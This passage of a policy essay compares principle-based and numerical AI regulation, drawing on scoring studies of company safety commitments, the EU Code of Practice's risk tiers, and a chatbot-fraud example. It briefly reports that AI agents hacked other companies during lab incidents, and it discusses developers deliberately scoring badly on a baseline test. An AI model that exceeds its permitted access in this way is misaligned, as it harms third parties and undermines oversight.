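Cost depends heavily on who has to comply. Schuett and colleagues think that developers of the most advanced models can cope with an uncertain principle because they are few and rich. A rule about fraud would also cover small firms that build chatbots on another company's model. These firms may well find a ready-made test cheaper than a lawyer's opinion on what "appropriate measures" means.

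How quickly numbers go out of date depends partly on where lawmakers put them. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, regulation and voluntary standards, which become more specific in that order. Legislation usually takes longest to change, though standards can also be slow to change if many parties have to agree. For fraud, a parliament could enact the principle, a regulator could set the pass mark, and a testing body could write the test requests. A new kind of fraud would then require only new requests. Under the "presumption of conformity" in EU law, authorities presume that a company meets the law if it follows a standard from an officially appointed body.

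Principles have an advantage in participation. The first 24 Hiroshima reports came from 18 large organisations, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten employees, according to Bogen and colleagues.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Outsiders can try to compare how well companies follow principles by scoring what the companies publish. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red teaming, security and watermarks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

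The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most had published nothing that earned a point.

The scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 points, or 75.6%. They awarded roughly half of the points, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. If both scorers were about equally generous, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.5, well below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for reliability when a score decides compliance. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. For example, Meta earned the point for the commitment to protect children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

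Four of the 30 indicators concern marking or identifying AI-generated audio and images, and a company that produces neither satisfies all four automatically. That gives it a starting score of 13%, as much as Apple scored in total.

The paper is also inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. Its text lists Palantir among the companies with no points for protecting model weights, but its table shows Palantir with all three points. Counting those points would raise Palantir's total from 37% to 47%, and the average for the whole commitment from 17% to 23%.

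Even when the score on every indicator is settled, the companies' ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. Google satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators and Microsoft 22, so Google leads by 77% to 73% if each indicator counts equally. But this gives public reporting, which has seven indicators, more weight than rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which have only two. If each commitment counts equally instead, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%, and neither method is obviously wrong.

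### Scores for safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each part first, and others checked the scores for consistency. The team works at SaferAI, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework.

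Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from across the 12 frameworks would still score only 54%.

Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of misuse. Neither states what probability of such harm it would accept, so an outsider can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance would stop a release. None of the 12 frameworks sets a measurable limit for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round refusals, and none has an equivalent of the 2% limit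 in the fraud example.

The overall score weights four parts equally: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions. Leaving out governance changes the ranking.

| Company | Four parts, equal weights | Without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

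A smaller change would reverse the top two. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other parts shared the rest equally. Anthropic's first place therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much governance should count.

Both studies grade documents, so they reward promises a company does not keep and give no credit for safeguards it keeps secret, however good. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results. They also give credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything dangerous. AI Lab Watch, a rival scorecard that counts other evidence such as research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta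 slightly ahead. A customer could not use any of these scores to find out how often a company's chatbot helps with fraud.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its safety framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will pause development" takes on a legal risk that it can avoid by writing "we may consider pausing development". Stelling and colleagues give lower scores for the second kind of wording, so a company that softens its commitments to reduce legal risk also lowers its score.

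### The EU's combination

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines principles with numbers that developers choose themselves. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety and security chapter as independent experts appointed by the European Commission. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act and say the chapter covers the duties of providers of the most advanced models. A developer may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in some other way that it meets the Act.

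A developer that signs has to define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. CSET explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and defined before the assessment. The developer then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the estimate with the tiers. It should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, adds that the comparison must include a safety margin for gaps in the tests and for the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards.

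For example, a developer might decide that its model reaches a tier for cyberattacks if it breaks into a simulated company network in 20% of attempts. In testing it succeeds in 12%. With a margin of 5 percentage points for imperfect testing, the developer treats the result as 17%, and the model stays below the tier. With a margin of 10 points, the same result would put it above. (The figures are invented.)

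The developer chooses the tier, the margin and the level of risk it will accept. *Governance-as-Code* proposes something similar for robustness, but under the Code nobody else sets a minimum figure. The main protection is that the developer makes these choices in advance, so if it has written down 20%, it cannot quietly raise the figure to 30% after a result of 25%.

The Code also requires evaluations to be internally valid (the result is not an artefact of the method), externally valid (the result is informative about behaviour outside the test) and reproducible. These are still principles, so the developer and the regulator have to work out how large a sample must be or how consistent a grader must be.

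Independent outsiders normally have to take part in the evaluations. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The exemption for similar models depends on the two models having comparable benchmark results and design, which a developer can usually establish only when both models are its own.

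The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer would have to assess fraud only if it was widespread enough to count as a further systemic risk, so the Code would probably do little about an ordinary chatbot that writes fake invoices.

### How the Code compares with OECD version 2.0

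| | EU Code, safety chapter | OECD version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers and deployers of many kinds |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, set in advance | A description of thresholds, or of how the organisation decides without them |
| Tests | Must be valid and reproducible, normally with outside evaluators | The organisation describes whatever tests it runs |
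| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office, before release | The public |
| Who judges the substance | The AI Office | Nobody officially |
| Worst consequence | Penalties under the AI Act | Removal from the OECD's list |

BCLP, a law firm, says the main document is a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer gives the AI Office before placing a model on the market. The developer must repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months. The Code asks developers to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Journalists and customers may therefore see less under the binding regime than under the voluntary one.

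The OECD's questionnaire and the EU's requirements overlap a good deal in subject. Ségerie and Salter (2026), in *Bridging frameworks*, report a June 2026 comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA found that 80% of the OECD's questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those questions, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partially. A company can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU in its OECD report. Using an OECD report for the EU is harder, because it may contain no measurements for the AI Office to assess.

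### Where enforcement stands

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

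The first case concerns AI agents that hacked other companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Some argue that its exemption for research covers a company's internal tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

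Nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will judge a developer's own risk tiers. The dispute so far is about the scope of the law, and a more precise pass mark would not have settled it.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators should start with principles for the most advanced AI and write more rules as practice matures. Writing a good rule requires knowing which behaviour reduces the risk, and in 2024 they thought that nobody knew this well enough. Developers had most of the expertise. A rule that prescribed the methods of the time could have locked in poor ones and given developers little reason to invent better ones. They also think a regulator can judge whether a safety measure is adequate much more easily than it can design one.

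Schuett and colleagues would still have regulators oversee developers. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators would need the power to correct bad practices and would have to hire experts quickly. Schuett and colleagues also accept that some requirements can be rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about each model.

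The hardest problem for Schuett and colleagues is that developers' interests differ from the public's, which weakens the case for both principles and rules. A developer with too little reason to care about safety will interpret a principle in its own favour and look for loopholes in a rule. Schuett and colleagues concede that it is unclear which approach this favours, and they rely on close supervision.

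Regulation does not always follow the recommended order of principles first and detailed rules later. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island and were also considered too burdensome. But nuclear technology came from the military, so the regulators at first knew more about it than the industry did, whereas the AI industry knows more than its regulators.

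Schuett and colleagues say more rules would be better if adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can write them down, if people outside the companies can improve on those measures, and if legal certainty is a major aim. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held overall. The conditions are much closer to holding for fraud than for loss of control, because people have studied fraud for centuries, banks know which types cost the most, and outsiders can write and run a test.

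### The case against waiting

The plan depends on expert supervision, which governments may not provide. If a government adopts the principles now and postpones hiring the experts, the result will be close to the OECD framework, in which nobody judges the substance. It may also be optimistic to assume that judging is much easier than writing rules. METR's specialist reviewers had access to Anthropic's internal report and still were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

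Companies' safety commitments don't always become more precise over time. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both removed specific commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but now says only that it "may" give them certain information. Stelling and colleagues point out that internal practice may not have changed and that the old commitments may have been badly designed. But if a regulator waits for companies to converge on a good number, the companies could drop their numbers instead.

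Some frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them. If several companies have such clauses, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them, whereas a fixed numerical limit set by a regulator would not change in response to what one developer did.

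How long to wait should depend on the requirement. For governance, combining the best provisions of all 12 frameworks would give a score of 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Good practices exist, many of them borrowed from banking and nuclear power, but most AI companies have not adopted them. A law could therefore already require an internal audit, for example. For analysing risk, the best provisions together reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet, and Schuett and colleagues' advice makes most sense in that situation.

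Delay also costs fraud victims money. In the earlier estimate of fraud losses, each percentage point in the rate at which a chatbot helps with fraud costs victims about $1 million a year. If a crude test would lower a chatbot's rate from 6% to 4%, waiting a year for a better test would cost victims $2 million for that chatbot alone. The regulator has to weigh this loss against the number of honest customers the chatbot would refuse because of the crude test.

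A regulator can reduce the dilemma by requiring the measurement before it sets the pass mark. For a year, every developer would have its chatbot take the same fraud test and publish the result, with no penalty for a bad one. The regulator would learn what rates are achievable and whether the test predicts losses, and customers could compare chatbots in the meantime. But developers who expect the pass mark to be based on the average result would have a reason to do badly that year. An outside tester would not prevent this, since a developer could still submit a chatbot that is worse than it could be. Publishing the results under the company's name would at least make a bad result embarrassing.

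### When each form fits

A numerical pass mark works best when the test can stay roughly the same while the technology changes. A request for a fake invoice will still be recognisable in five years, but a test of how well agents respect their limits may be obsolete within months. The harm should also be frequent and visible enough for someone to check whether better scores are associated with less harm. This is possible for fraud, at least if banks share their data, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

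Someone independent must also be able to take the measurement. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed how badly a numerical limit can work when the factory chooses and pays the person who reports the number. If a regulator cannot arrange independent testing, a precise limit may give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

Principles suit risks that people do not yet understand well and organisations too different to take the same test. Principles need a supervisor with the knowledge and power to reject a poor answer. Without such a supervisor, a public report is still useful for learning what companies do, but it is weak evidence that their measures are adequate.

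Cyberattacks fall in between. Testers can measure some of a model's hacking skills but can't yet use the results to estimate damage reliably, and both the attacks and the defences keep changing. For cyberattacks, it is reasonable to make developers commit to their own thresholds in advance, as the EU does, provided that a regulator can reject thresholds that are too lax. For fraud, a regulator could go further today and set the 2% limit itself, using new requests for each test and adding a second limit on how often the model refuses honest customers.
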